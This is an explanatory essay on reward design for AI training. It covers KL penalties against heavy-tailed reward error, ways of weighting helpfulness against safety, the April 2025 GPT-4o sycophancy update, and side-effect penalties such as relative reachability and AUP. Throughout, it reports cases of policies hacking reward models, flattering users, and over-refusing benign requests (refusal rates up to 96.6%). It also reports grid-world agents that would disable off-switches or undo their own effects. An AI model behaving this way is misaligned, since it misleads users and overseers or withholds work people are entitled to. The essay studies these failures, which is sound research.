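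Suppose errors have a heavy tail, where the chance of an error above x is 1/x². A policy could copy the reference model except once in every 100,000 answers, when it picks one with an error above a million. This would raise the average proxy reward by at least 10 while moving the policy only about 0.00015 nats from the reference model. Even at β = 1,000, the penalty would be just 0.15. Rarer and more extreme answers would give the same gain with an even smaller penalty.

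This trick fails when the error has a light tail. If the chance of an error above x is exp(−x), the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and moving to more extreme answers doesn't reduce that amount.

The general theorem is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If true utility is light-tailed, these policies are no more useful than the reference model in the limit. Raising β can't fix this, because for any finite β, the divergence can be small enough to keep the penalty near zero.

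The theorem for light tails is much more optimistic. If error and utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy's average utility grows without bound as β approaches zero. A weaker penalty is then better. The reason is that answers with very high proxy rewards tend to owe part of their score to real quality. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the case where both quantities follow a normal distribution:

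real share of a gain in proxy reward = variance of utility / (variance of utility + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy reward is real.

This optimistic case doesn't match most of the experiments above, where the gold score eventually falls. At least one of its assumptions must therefore fail, most likely independence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges that error and utility do not seem to be independent in practice. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, a policy can gain reward by adding padding that makes its answers worse.

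The paper also measures the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models. A model based on Pythia 1.4B scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Starling 7B-alpha scored 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed for the Pythia model and for Starling on the Llama texts, but it was unclear whether Starling's scores on random sequences were light-tailed.

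Random samples rarely include extreme cases, so the experimenters also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary Llama outputs, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. The search therefore did not find the kind of exploit the theorem describes, in which a policy gains a lot of reward while staying close to Llama.

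These measurements are reassuring, but they cover only two fairly small reward models, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed error without proving it. The heavy-tail theorem is also limited, because it proves that bad policies exist but not that training would find them. A developer can also rule out the catastrophic case by using a reward with a fixed maximum, though this doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the judges could give at most 9 points, and the policies still learned to exploit them.

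Adjusting β to meet a KL target might not help with heavy tails either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that a policy at its KL limit can still raise its reward by making its exploits more extreme. To stay within the limit, it must then either exploit less often or lower the quality of its ordinary answers, and lowering their quality reduces its reward less.

### How far and in which direction

Ono and colleagues argue that the KL penalty controls how far a policy moves, whereas their own method controls which directions it moves in. The formula for the best policy supports this description of the penalty. Taking logarithms gives:

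log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z

Halving β doubles the gap between any two answers' log-ratios but doesn't change their order, because the reward model alone determines which answers gain most. If the reward model scores an exploit above an honest answer, every β shifts the odds towards the exploit, though a larger β shifts them less.

Experiments also show that policies about equally far from the initial policy can differ greatly in quality. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of allowing for errors in the reward model. One maximises the reward under the worst plausible error. The other minimises regret, which is how much worse the policy does than the best alternative would have done under the same error. At their best points, the two policies were 33.3 and 32.5 nats from the initial policy and had gained 2.55 and 2.53 points of proxy reward. But the first gained only 0.79 points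 of gold reward, while the second gained 1.43. Neither method used a KL penalty, and a limit on KL would have treated the two policies almost identically.

Reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, are an even more direct test. In theory, k complete rounds at β should match a single round at β/k, because each round applies the factor exp(r/β) again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed β of 0.06, which should match after five resets. The proxy rewards were similar at that point, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. None of the fixed values of β matched the results from resets, although lowering β in steps narrowed the gap.

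The paper's explanation is that long training between resets brings the policy to a region where small changes to it barely affect the reward, and that reward models tend to be more accurate in such regions. Resets raised the win rate on the summarisation task by 8 to 16 percentage points for three of four models, but made almost no difference for the fourth.

Ono and colleagues' method adjusts the direction of each update. For every sampled answer, it calculates the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would flip the answer from above average to below average, or the reverse. If that change is tiny, the method gives the answer less weight in training or reverses its effect. At β = 0.01, this raised Pythia 1B's final win rate from 21% to 60%. At β = 0.001, the gold score still collapsed, so the method still needed the KL penalty.

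It also added a new number to tune, the share of answers whose effect it reverses. For Pythia 1B, a share of 0.4 gave the 60% result, while 0.1 gave 20%, no better than ordinary training. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, 0.1 was the best of the six values tried.

A better reward model can correct the direction in which training pushes the model. When Ono and colleagues generated five times as many preference judgements and retuned β, the win rate of ordinary training rose from 21% to 63% for Pythia 1B and from 67% to 95% for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

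In real training, however, β has some influence on direction. Gao and colleagues found that penalised policies earned more proxy reward at the same distance. This is probably because unpenalised training also drifts in ways that don't affect the reward, and the penalty discourages this drift. The penalty thus shifts the direction towards the proxy. In models trained with DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found that changes in an answer's probability followed its length more closely when the limit on KL was tighter. They suggest that a model with little room to move relies more on simple features, which may not be the ones people care about.

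The reference model also affects which answers training favors, because the penalty discourages answers that the reference model rarely gives, whether or not they are harmful. Suppose the exploit in the two-answer example is a long, confident answer that the reference model already gives 10% of the time. At β = 1, its share would rise to 45%, compared with 0.7% for the rare exploit with the same reward. Raising β to 10 would limit the share to 12%, but training would then also make a genuine improvement worth two points only 1.2 times as likely relative to the alternatives.

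## How are helpfulness and safety weighed against each other in training?

The KL penalty weighs one proxy reward against drift, but developers of chat models usually have several rewards to combine. One reward model may score an answer's helpfulness, another its safety, and simple programs may check its format. Training requires a single number for each answer, so developers must decide how to combine the scores. *Reward Transformation and Combination* finds "no obvious principle" for doing this, because nobody has defined the goal of alignment precisely.

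### Sums, switches and products

The simplest rule for combining helpfulness and safety scores is a weighted sum. A switch uses one score in some cases and a different score in others, and a product multiplies the scores. The table below applies these rules to three possible answers to a question with both innocent and harmful uses. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Detailed answer (helpfulness 0.9, safety 0.3) | General answer (0.5, 0.9) | Refusal (0.1, 1.0) | Winner |
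|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness + safety | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | General |
| 3 × helpfulness + safety | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 | Detailed |
| Helpfulness + 5 × safety | 2.4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | Refusal |
| Helpfulness × safety | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.10 | General |
| Safety score if below 0.5, otherwise helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | General |
| Safety score if below 0.2, otherwise helpfulness | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Detailed |

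If the helpfulness and safety scores are added together, any of the three answers can score highest, depending on the weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for practitioners, suggests giving safety twice the weight of helpfulness because harmful content is a much worse failure than a mediocre answer. This supports giving safety more weight, but doesn't justify choosing a factor of two over three or five.

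A sum also lets a model offset a bad score on one term with good scores on others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that earned one reward for correct answers and others for good habits, such as avoiding redundant steps. The agent could earn the rewards for good habits even when its answer was wrong, and they were often easier to earn.

### The safety switch in Llama 2

Meta's report on its open chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), documents a switch in unusual detail. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model struggled to judge both. It also tagged training prompts that might lead to unsafe answers. The combined reward was:

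- the safety score, if the prompt had a tag or the safety score was below 0.15
- the helpfulness score otherwise

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers flagged at the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision 0.89), but the threshold flagged only 55% of the unsafe answers (recall 0.55). Training still used the safety score for some of the remaining 45%, because it always did so when the prompt was tagged. If the prompt had no tag, training scored a missed unsafe answer on helpfulness alone.

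Meta then rescaled the combined score to stabilise training and to balance the reward against the KL penalty. It first applied the logit function, log(score/(1 − score)), which turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into about 2.2 and 0.99 into about 4.6. It then "whitened" the results, which normally means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. The KL penalty's coefficient, β, was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. So besides choosing the threshold of 0.15, Meta also chose the reward's scale and set β by hand.

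The reward jumps sharply at the threshold. For an untagged prompt, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward before whitening of 2.2 if its safety score is 0.16, but −1.8 if its safety score is 0.14. A perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets −2.9, so the switch can rank an unhelpful answer below an unsafe one. Precision and recall measure how well the threshold sorts answers, but not how the trained model would differ if Meta had chosen 0.10 or 0.20.

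### Switches and products in later recipes

Several later recipes also choose the reward by the type of prompt. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a harmfulness score for harmful prompts and a general preference model for harmless ones, which gave a better trade-off than one preference model for everything. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds its rewards without visible weights and picks a safety or helpfulness reward model based on the dataset each prompt came from. It uses preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

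In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team first trained a 4-billion-parameter model with no weight on helpfulness, giving a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for anything else. According to one judge, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The team then tried a reward based on a helpfulness score, capped at −10 for unsafe answers and at −5 for refusals. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, while the share of safe answers was 86.5% according to the same judge and 98.1% according to another.

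A developer who caps the reward at −10 for unsafe answers and −5 for refusals is also choosing how much risk to tolerate, perhaps without working it out. Suppose a safe, ordinary answer scores 0. If an attempted answer has probability p of being unsafe, its average reward is −10p, so training favors answering over refusing until p reaches 50%. With a cap of −50 for unsafe answers, training would favor refusing once p passed 10%.

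OpenAI's "safe-completion" method, which it used in GPT-5, replaces the caps with a product. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain, one reward model grades safety from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with policy. Another grades helpfulness from 0 to 1 and gives credit for safe alternatives and well-explained refusals. The reward is simply:

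reward = helpfulness × safety

A response with a severe violation scores zero however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores low however safe it is. There is no explicit coefficient, but the grading scale still sets the trade-off, because someone has to decide how far a minor violation should lower the safety grade. If the safety grader in the earlier example gave the detailed answer 0.6 instead of 0.3, its product would rise to 0.54, above that of the general answer.

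Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two otherwise matched models. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the other model, and found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The difference in severity was clearer in the released models, where 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to prompts related to biological risks carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% for the earlier model o3. But those two models differ in many other ways, and even the matched pair were trained with different example answers as well as different rewards. The experiments therefore support the method as a whole without isolating the effect of multiplying the scores.

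Other reward formulas combine addition and multiplication. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives 1.5 points for a safe answer to a harmful prompt. On a sensitive but acceptable prompt, it gives 0.5 points for safety and 1.0 for complying, so a needless refusal loses two thirds of the available reward. Certain retrieval faults each subtract 0.4, and an invented tool call multiplies the total by zero.

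### Fitting the weights to a ranking

A developer may find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to say how many points each deserves. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, use such rankings to set the weights. Their method at OpenAI starts with short statements about an answer, such as "contains an apology" or "uses judgemental language". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is then:

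total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The features are these probabilities and a few summaries of them. There are 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the model should comply, refuse firmly or decline with care.

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four answers of differing quality for each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them by written rules. For every pair, the fitting procedure penalizes the weights unless the better answer's total reward is at least 1 point higher. For example, if the helpfulness model scores a proper refusal at 0.2 and a dangerous answer at 1.5, the refusal's weighted rule score must be at least 2.3 points higher to avoid a penalty. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and the weights are in the helpfulness model's units, which avoids much of the scaling problem.

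Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand. They gave an ideal answer 1 point, a merely acceptable one 1/3, an undesirable one −1/3 and one with disallowed content −1, and then repeated the run with all the weights ten times as large. The results for their medium-sized model were:

| Safety reward | Answers free of disallowed content | Benign requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
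|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Human safety ratings | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Rules, fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Rules, hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Rules, hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

(The appendix appears to swap the headings of the first two measures, so the labels here follow the paper's written description of the results.)

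A tenfold change in the weights moved safety and over-refusal by less than three percentage points each, but the style of refusals went from almost always wrong to mostly right.

Even with fitted weights, Mu and colleagues still had to write the rules and the ranking and choose the mix of training prompts. Varying the ratio of prompts that called for refusal to prompts that called for compliance produced a clear tradeoff between safety and over-refusal, much as changing a weight would.

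### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the company trains its models on several reward signals and that the relative weighting of these signals shapes behaviour. The April update added fresher data, changes to memory, and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

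The link between the weighting and the sycophancy is less certain. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but calls this an early assessment. It adds that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. OpenAI doesn't give the weights, identify the primary signal, or report a run without the thumbs data, which would show how much that data contributed.

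If training code divides the combined reward by its standard deviation, adding a new signal can weaken an old one even if the old one's coefficient stays the same. For example, adding an unrelated signal with the same standard deviation as the original reward raises the combined standard deviation by a factor of about 1.41, so each point of the original reward counts for about 29% less. Whether this happened in GPT-4o's training is unknown.

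OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for different reasons. Its offline evaluations looked good, but none that it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small trial with real users also looked good. One of its measures was the thumbs feedback that training had just begun to reward, so the trial was poorly suited to exposing a flaw in that feedback. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

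### Penalties that add up

Penalties can also be reasonable one at a time and harmful together. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a language model with only 0.5 billion parameters to write social media posts, using past engagement on the network Bluesky to estimate how good a post was. The good posts typically earned between 0.1 and 0.8. They then added penalties for various faults:

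| Fault | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Echoing the prompt | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Too little variety between answers | 0.1 |
| Repetition within an answer | 0.15 to 0.2 |
| Suspicious patterns | 0.2 |
| Empty answer | 0.2 |

Even at the lower figures, the penalties add up to 0.85, more than a good post could usually earn. According to Krishnan and Evans, the model learned that any creative attempt risked several penalties at once. It began to echo its prompt and then its standing instructions, because the one penalty meant to prevent echoing was smaller than the combined penalties for a failed attempt.

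Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60 to 75% and recommend keeping the largest possible total penalty below half of a typical positive reward. Their figures are inconsistent: they give 0.85 both as the harmful total and as the total after the cut, down from 2.8. A total of 0.85 would also exceed their recommended limit. They reworded the standing instructions too, so the lower penalties may not fully explain the recovery. The case involves one small system and no controlled comparison, so it is better evidence of how stacking penalties can go wrong than of how often it does.

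### Bad signals or bad weights?

One objection is that the signals, not the weights, caused these failures. Thumbs-up ratings reward flattery, so any positive weight on them pushes a model toward it. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

The work by Mu and colleagues is strong evidence for this view. Their first model trained on human safety ratings refused every benign request in the evaluation. This happened because the ratings included too few low-rated refusals of benign prompts, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's data. After they added low-ranked refusals, the large model refused about 15% of benign requests in the human evaluation. Correcting the ratings thus affected over-refusal far more than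 multiplying the hand-set weights by ten.

Weights can still matter when the signals stay the same. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trained models that handle both images and text with a reward for safety and a penalty for refusing benign requests. With roughly equal weights, the models swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests, so the final recipe gives safety a much larger weight. In *SAVeR²* (2026), by contrast, equal weights on non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness worked best, and giving consistency or usefulness four times the weight of the others made training unstable. Equal weights are therefore no safer as a default than any other ratio, because their effect depends on the rewards being weighted.

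A weight also determines how much damage a flawed signal can do. OpenAI says thumbs ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Training might use some of that information if the weight is small enough for the primary reward to dominate, but a large weight would reward flattery.

Developers would have to choose how to weigh helpfulness against safety even if they could measure both perfectly. For example, two perfect graders might agree that a detailed answer about a virus would help a student a great deal and an attacker slightly, but the developer would still have to decide whether training should reward that answer more than a vaguer one.

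## How heavily should side effects be penalised?

The rewards and penalties in chat-model training address faults that developers can name, such as unsafe answers or needless refusals. A household robot can also do damage that nobody thought to list. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that should get from A to B as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. The reward covers only speed, so the agent walks into the vase. A general penalty for changing the world would protect the vase, but it would also penalise a cooking agent for breaking eggs.

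A strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out every omelette, however much people wanted one. Krakovna and colleagues set a price instead:

total reward = task reward − λ × impact

The side-effect weight λ must be large enough that the penalty for breaking a vase exceeds the reward for saving a few steps, but small enough that the penalty for breaking eggs stays below the reward for making an omelette.

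### How wide is the safe range?

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route that breaks things, take a careful route that mostly doesn't, or stay where it is.

| Plan | Task reward | Impact | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 10 | 4 | 8 | 6 | −30 |
| Careful route | 8 | 1 | 7.5 | 7 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The careful route earns 2 fewer points of reward than the fast route but causes 3 fewer units of impact, so it scores higher once λ exceeds 2/3. It also beats doing nothing as long as λ is below 8. Any λ between 2/3 and 8 therefore works, and a developer would probably find a value in that twelvefold range within a few tries.

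Like β, though, λ depends on the units of the reward. If the developer divides all the rewards by 10, the careful route scores highest only for λ between 0.067 and 0.8. At λ = 1 it now scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the robot does nothing.

The safe range also depends on how well the impact measure separates the two routes. If the careful route had an impact of 3 instead of 1, it would score highest only for λ between 2 and 2.67. At an impact of 3.2 or more, no value of λ would give it the highest score outright.

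A λ that works today may stop working when the robot gets better at planning. Suppose the robot finds a new plan with a reward of 30 and an impact of 5. At λ = 1 the new plan scores 25, compared with 7 for the careful route. The careful route now wins only for λ between 5.5 and 8, although nothing in the house has changed.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by the options that an action closes off. A state is one complete arrangement of the world, and its reachability is 1 if the agent can eventually bring it about and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version shrinks with distance, so at a discount of 0.99 a state ten steps away counts as about 0.90.) The measure compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

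impact = average over all states of max(reachability from baseline − reachability from current state, 0)

A world with two vases has four possible states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The agent starts with both vases whole and can reach all four. Once it breaks one vase, it can reach only two of them, so the impact is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the impact is 0.75.

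Relative reachability corrects a flaw in simpler penalties, which check only whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. Those penalties reach their maximum after one broken vase, so breaking a hundred more adds no penalty. But the formula for relative reachability also determines how much each side effect counts relative to others. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so in a world of ten vases the first adds 0.5 to the impact and the tenth adds about 0.001. A λ just large enough to protect the first vase would be about 500 times too small to protect the tenth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps learned from human feedback, which would add many more weights to get right.

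The choice of baseline also affects behaviour. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop changes that it didn't cause. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt so that nobody can eat it. If the baseline is the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own effects. When rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt, it collects the reward, then puts the vase back so that it breaks, as it would have without the agent. The stepwise baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

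Krakovna and colleagues tested these combinations in small grid worlds. In one, an agent taking the shortest path to the goal would push a box permanently into a corner, while on a slightly longer path it would push the box aside. An agent with no penalty took the shortest path. With relative reachability, it took the longer path under all three baselines. The simpler return-to-baseline penalty failed under all three, because neither path allowed an exact return and so both incurred the maximum penalty.

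For each penalty in each world, the experimenters tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average performance. (They call the weight β, but it does the same job as λ.) They report scores for the best weight only, so we know that some weight works but not how many do. They chose that weight using a hidden performance score that took account of whether the side effect had happened. A developer who had such a score for every possible side effect could put it in the reward and wouldn't need a general penalty.

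### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), needs a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns how much reward it could eventually collect if it took a given action now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The calculation has four steps:

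1. For each auxiliary goal, find the difference between its value after the action and its value after doing nothing, ignoring the sign.
2. Add up these differences to get the penalty.
3. Divide by a scale term, such as the total value of all the auxiliary goals after doing nothing.
4. Multiply by λ and subtract the result from the task reward.

Suppose an agent could earn 6 points for one auxiliary goal and 4 for another after doing nothing. If pushing a crate into a corner changed these values to 3 and 5, the penalty would be 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale term would be 6 + 4 = 10. At λ = 0.67, the push would reduce the task reward by 0.67 × 4/10, or about 0.27 points.

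AUP penalises gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes more able to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not cover this.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and a hidden score that subtracted 2 for the side effect. The default settings were λ = 0.67, a discount of 0.996 and 30 random auxiliary goals. In the world with a crate, the agent caused the side effect when λ was small. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the task's goal in any world. Reaching it ended the episode, which reduced the value of every auxiliary goal to zero. The penalty then equalled the scale term, so the total reward for success was 1 − λ.

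This cut-off at 1 is useful because it holds whichever random goals the agent receives. But in the switch world, the agent had to accept being switched off, even though it would then miss its goal. The version of AUP that learned without planning ahead left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, so no single λ gave the best outcome in both this world and the crate world. Turner and colleagues solved this by changing the measure so that the agent used a perfect model to simulate nine steps ahead. It then got the best outcome in all five worlds at λ = 0.67.

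They also changed AUP's other design choices one at a time:

| Version | Avoids trapping crate | Avoids hitting person | Leaves off-switch alone | Rescues vase for good | Leaves pallet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty on losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Baseline of never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
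| AUP without planning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

All the AUP versions in the table used the same λ, so their results differ because they measure side effects differently. Relative reachability used a λ of 0.2 and a baseline in which the agent never acts. Turner and colleagues expect it would also pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains.

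### What the scale term fixes

The auxiliary rewards have no natural units, so the penalty is divided by the scale term to cancel the effect of whatever units the designer chooses. If the designer multiplies both auxiliary rewards in the crate example by 100, the penalty becomes 400 and the scale term 1,000, so the ratio is still 0.4.

Adding a constant does change the penalty's strength. If every value rises by 20, the differences between actions stay the same, but the scale term grows from 10 to 50, so the ratio falls to 0.08 and the penalty becomes five times weaker. Turner and colleagues prove that neither multiplication nor addition affects AUP if the scale term is itself a penalty, such as the penalty for some mild reference action, because the constant then cancels everywhere. Their experiments used the simpler scale term, which doesn't have this property. The version that does also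 requires someone to choose the reference action.

The scale term doesn't adjust for the units of the task reward, so λ must still change with them. A λ of 0.2 in these worlds, where the goal is worth 1 point, is as strong as a λ of 10 in the worlds used by Krakovna and colleagues, where the goal is worth 50. A designer who changes the reward from 1 to 50 must therefore multiply λ by 50, despite having no new doubts about the reward. This fits poorly with Turner and colleagues' suggestion that λ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the task reward may be.

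Designers also have to choose the baseline, the discount and the auxiliary goals. In the crate world, a discount of about 0.996 worked best. Lower values led to large penalties for ordinary movement, while values closer to 1 made the auxiliary goals harder to learn. Choosing the auxiliary goals was fairly easy there, because five random ones were enough.

### Larger worlds

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test built from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, and a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. A hidden score measures the damage to green patterns unrelated to the task.

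They trained agents with a simple penalty of λ points for every cell that differed from its starting state. In the table, the percentage is the share of the available task score the agent earned, and the second number is damage to green patterns (lower is better).

| Task | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, static world | 48%, 0.35 | 48%, 0.33 | 42%, 0.21 | 26%, 0.13 |
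| Remove patterns, static world | 76%, 0.27 | 70%, 0.21 | 70%, 0.19 | 49%, 0.12 |
| Create patterns, random changes | 48%, 0.27 | 39%, 0.22 | 29%, 0.23 | 3%, 0.07 |
| Remove patterns, random changes | 76%, 0.28 | 70%, 0.23 | 29%, 0.10 | 1%, 0.01 |

Wainwright and Eckersley consider λ = 1 a good compromise for the static worlds, although the agents still did considerable damage. In the worlds with random changes, the same value lowered the agents' scores by about 40% on one task and 62% on the other. In a separate task, where the agent only had to find the exit, a λ of just 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage. This is among the clearest examples of fragility in the literature, though the navigation agents had no memory and often got stuck even without a penalty.

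Much of the trouble comes from using the starting state as the baseline. The agent is penalised for random changes whatever it does, and this drowns out the task reward. It can also reduce its penalty by destroying new patterns as they appear. On the removal task with random changes, a penalty weight (λ) of 0.5 raised the disturbance to the randomly changing patterns from 0.09 to 0.91.

AUP worked better. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained an agent in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, produced by a small network that compressed the agent's view to one number. The agent first learned to pursue this goal, then trained on the real task while the penalty weight λ rose linearly from 0.001 to 0.1. The gradual increase let it learn the task before looking for less damaging ways to do it. If the penalty is too large before the agent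 has learned anything useful, the agent can avoid it by doing nothing.

The experimenters tuned their settings on one easy pattern-creation task, then used them on three others. On the tuning task, AUP caused 28% as much damage as the same training algorithm with no penalty. On the other three tasks it caused 39%, 63% and about 75% as much. It earned slightly more reward than the unpenalised agent on the first of these and less on the second. The same weight reduced damage on every task, but the size of the reduction was hard to predict. It also depended on the particular levels: in a later set of runs on the tuning task, AUP with the default settings still caused just over half as much damage as the unpenalised agent.

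The experimenters also tried final λ values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. At 0.5 the agent was more cautious, and as λ rose further it stopped moving entirely. These values can't be compared directly with the 0.67 from the grid worlds, because the SafeLife version averages the changes over the auxiliary goals and has no scale term. One auxiliary goal worked well in SafeLife, while four or eight did worse, the reverse of the pattern in the grid worlds.

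### Starting from extreme caution

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues observe that a designer can "seemingly" start with a large λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. The first useful behaviour should then be among the most cautious. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the advice without the word "seemingly".

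Starting with a high λ and lowering it in steps is safer than picking a value at once, because early mistakes produce an idle agent instead of a destructive one. But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a fixed step can jump straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. They cite an earlier warning by Armstrong and Levinstein that the range of useful λ values may be very small and hard to find safely.

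For example, suppose the delivery robot's careful route has an impact of 3, so the safe range for λ is 2 to 2.67. A developer who starts at λ = 6 and halves it each time will see the robot do nothing at 6 and 3, then take the fast route at 1.5. Cutting λ by less than a quarter each time would guarantee at least one value in the safe range, but the developer doesn't know how wide the range is.

The gap is wider if the impact measure assigns much more impact to disasters than to useful plans. Suppose no plan can earn more than 1 point, and a useful plan earns 0.5 with an impact of 1. The agent starts to prefer the useful plan to inaction when λ falls below 0.5. A disaster that earns the full point with an impact of 10 becomes more attractive than the useful plan only when λ falls below about 0.056, so the developer has a ninefold margin. If the disaster's impact were only 2, there would be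 no margin, even with a cautious schedule.

The developer also needs to know which starting values of λ are cautious. In the AUP grid worlds, any λ above 1 keeps the agent from finishing a task worth 1 point. The SafeLife version of AUP has no scale term, so it has no comparable reference value.

The SafeLife results suggest that an idle agent can also be misleading, because a heavy penalty may have kept it from learning the task even though a careful and useful policy exists at the same λ. A developer who assumes λ is too high would then lower it further than necessary. Raising λ during training helps, but the developer still needs to test each final value separately.

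The hardest part is knowing when to stop lowering λ. Someone must check that the first useful agent is also harmless, and it may cause damage that nobody is looking for. Developers may also face pressure to keep lowering λ once the agent is useful. Turner and colleagues warn that where AUP reduces performance, developers may cut corners on safety to gain a competitive advantage.

### When no weight is right

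Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant run by an AI system that is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions each yield production worth 10 points, but one releases 2 tonnes of toxic waste and the other releases 6 tonnes of harmless oxygen. If the penalty is λ points per tonne, the toxic reaction scores 10 − 2λ and the harmless one scores 10 − 6λ. The toxic reaction scores higher at every positive λ, and when λ exceeds 5 the system shuts the plant down because both scores are negative. The developer can fix this only by changing what the penalty measures, which means deciding which effects are bad. General impact penalties were supposed to reduce the need for that decision.

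*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found a related limit to heavier penalties. Multiplying the penalties in a scoring rubric by up to 20 narrowed or slowed language models' search for loopholes but did not change what the models were optimising for.

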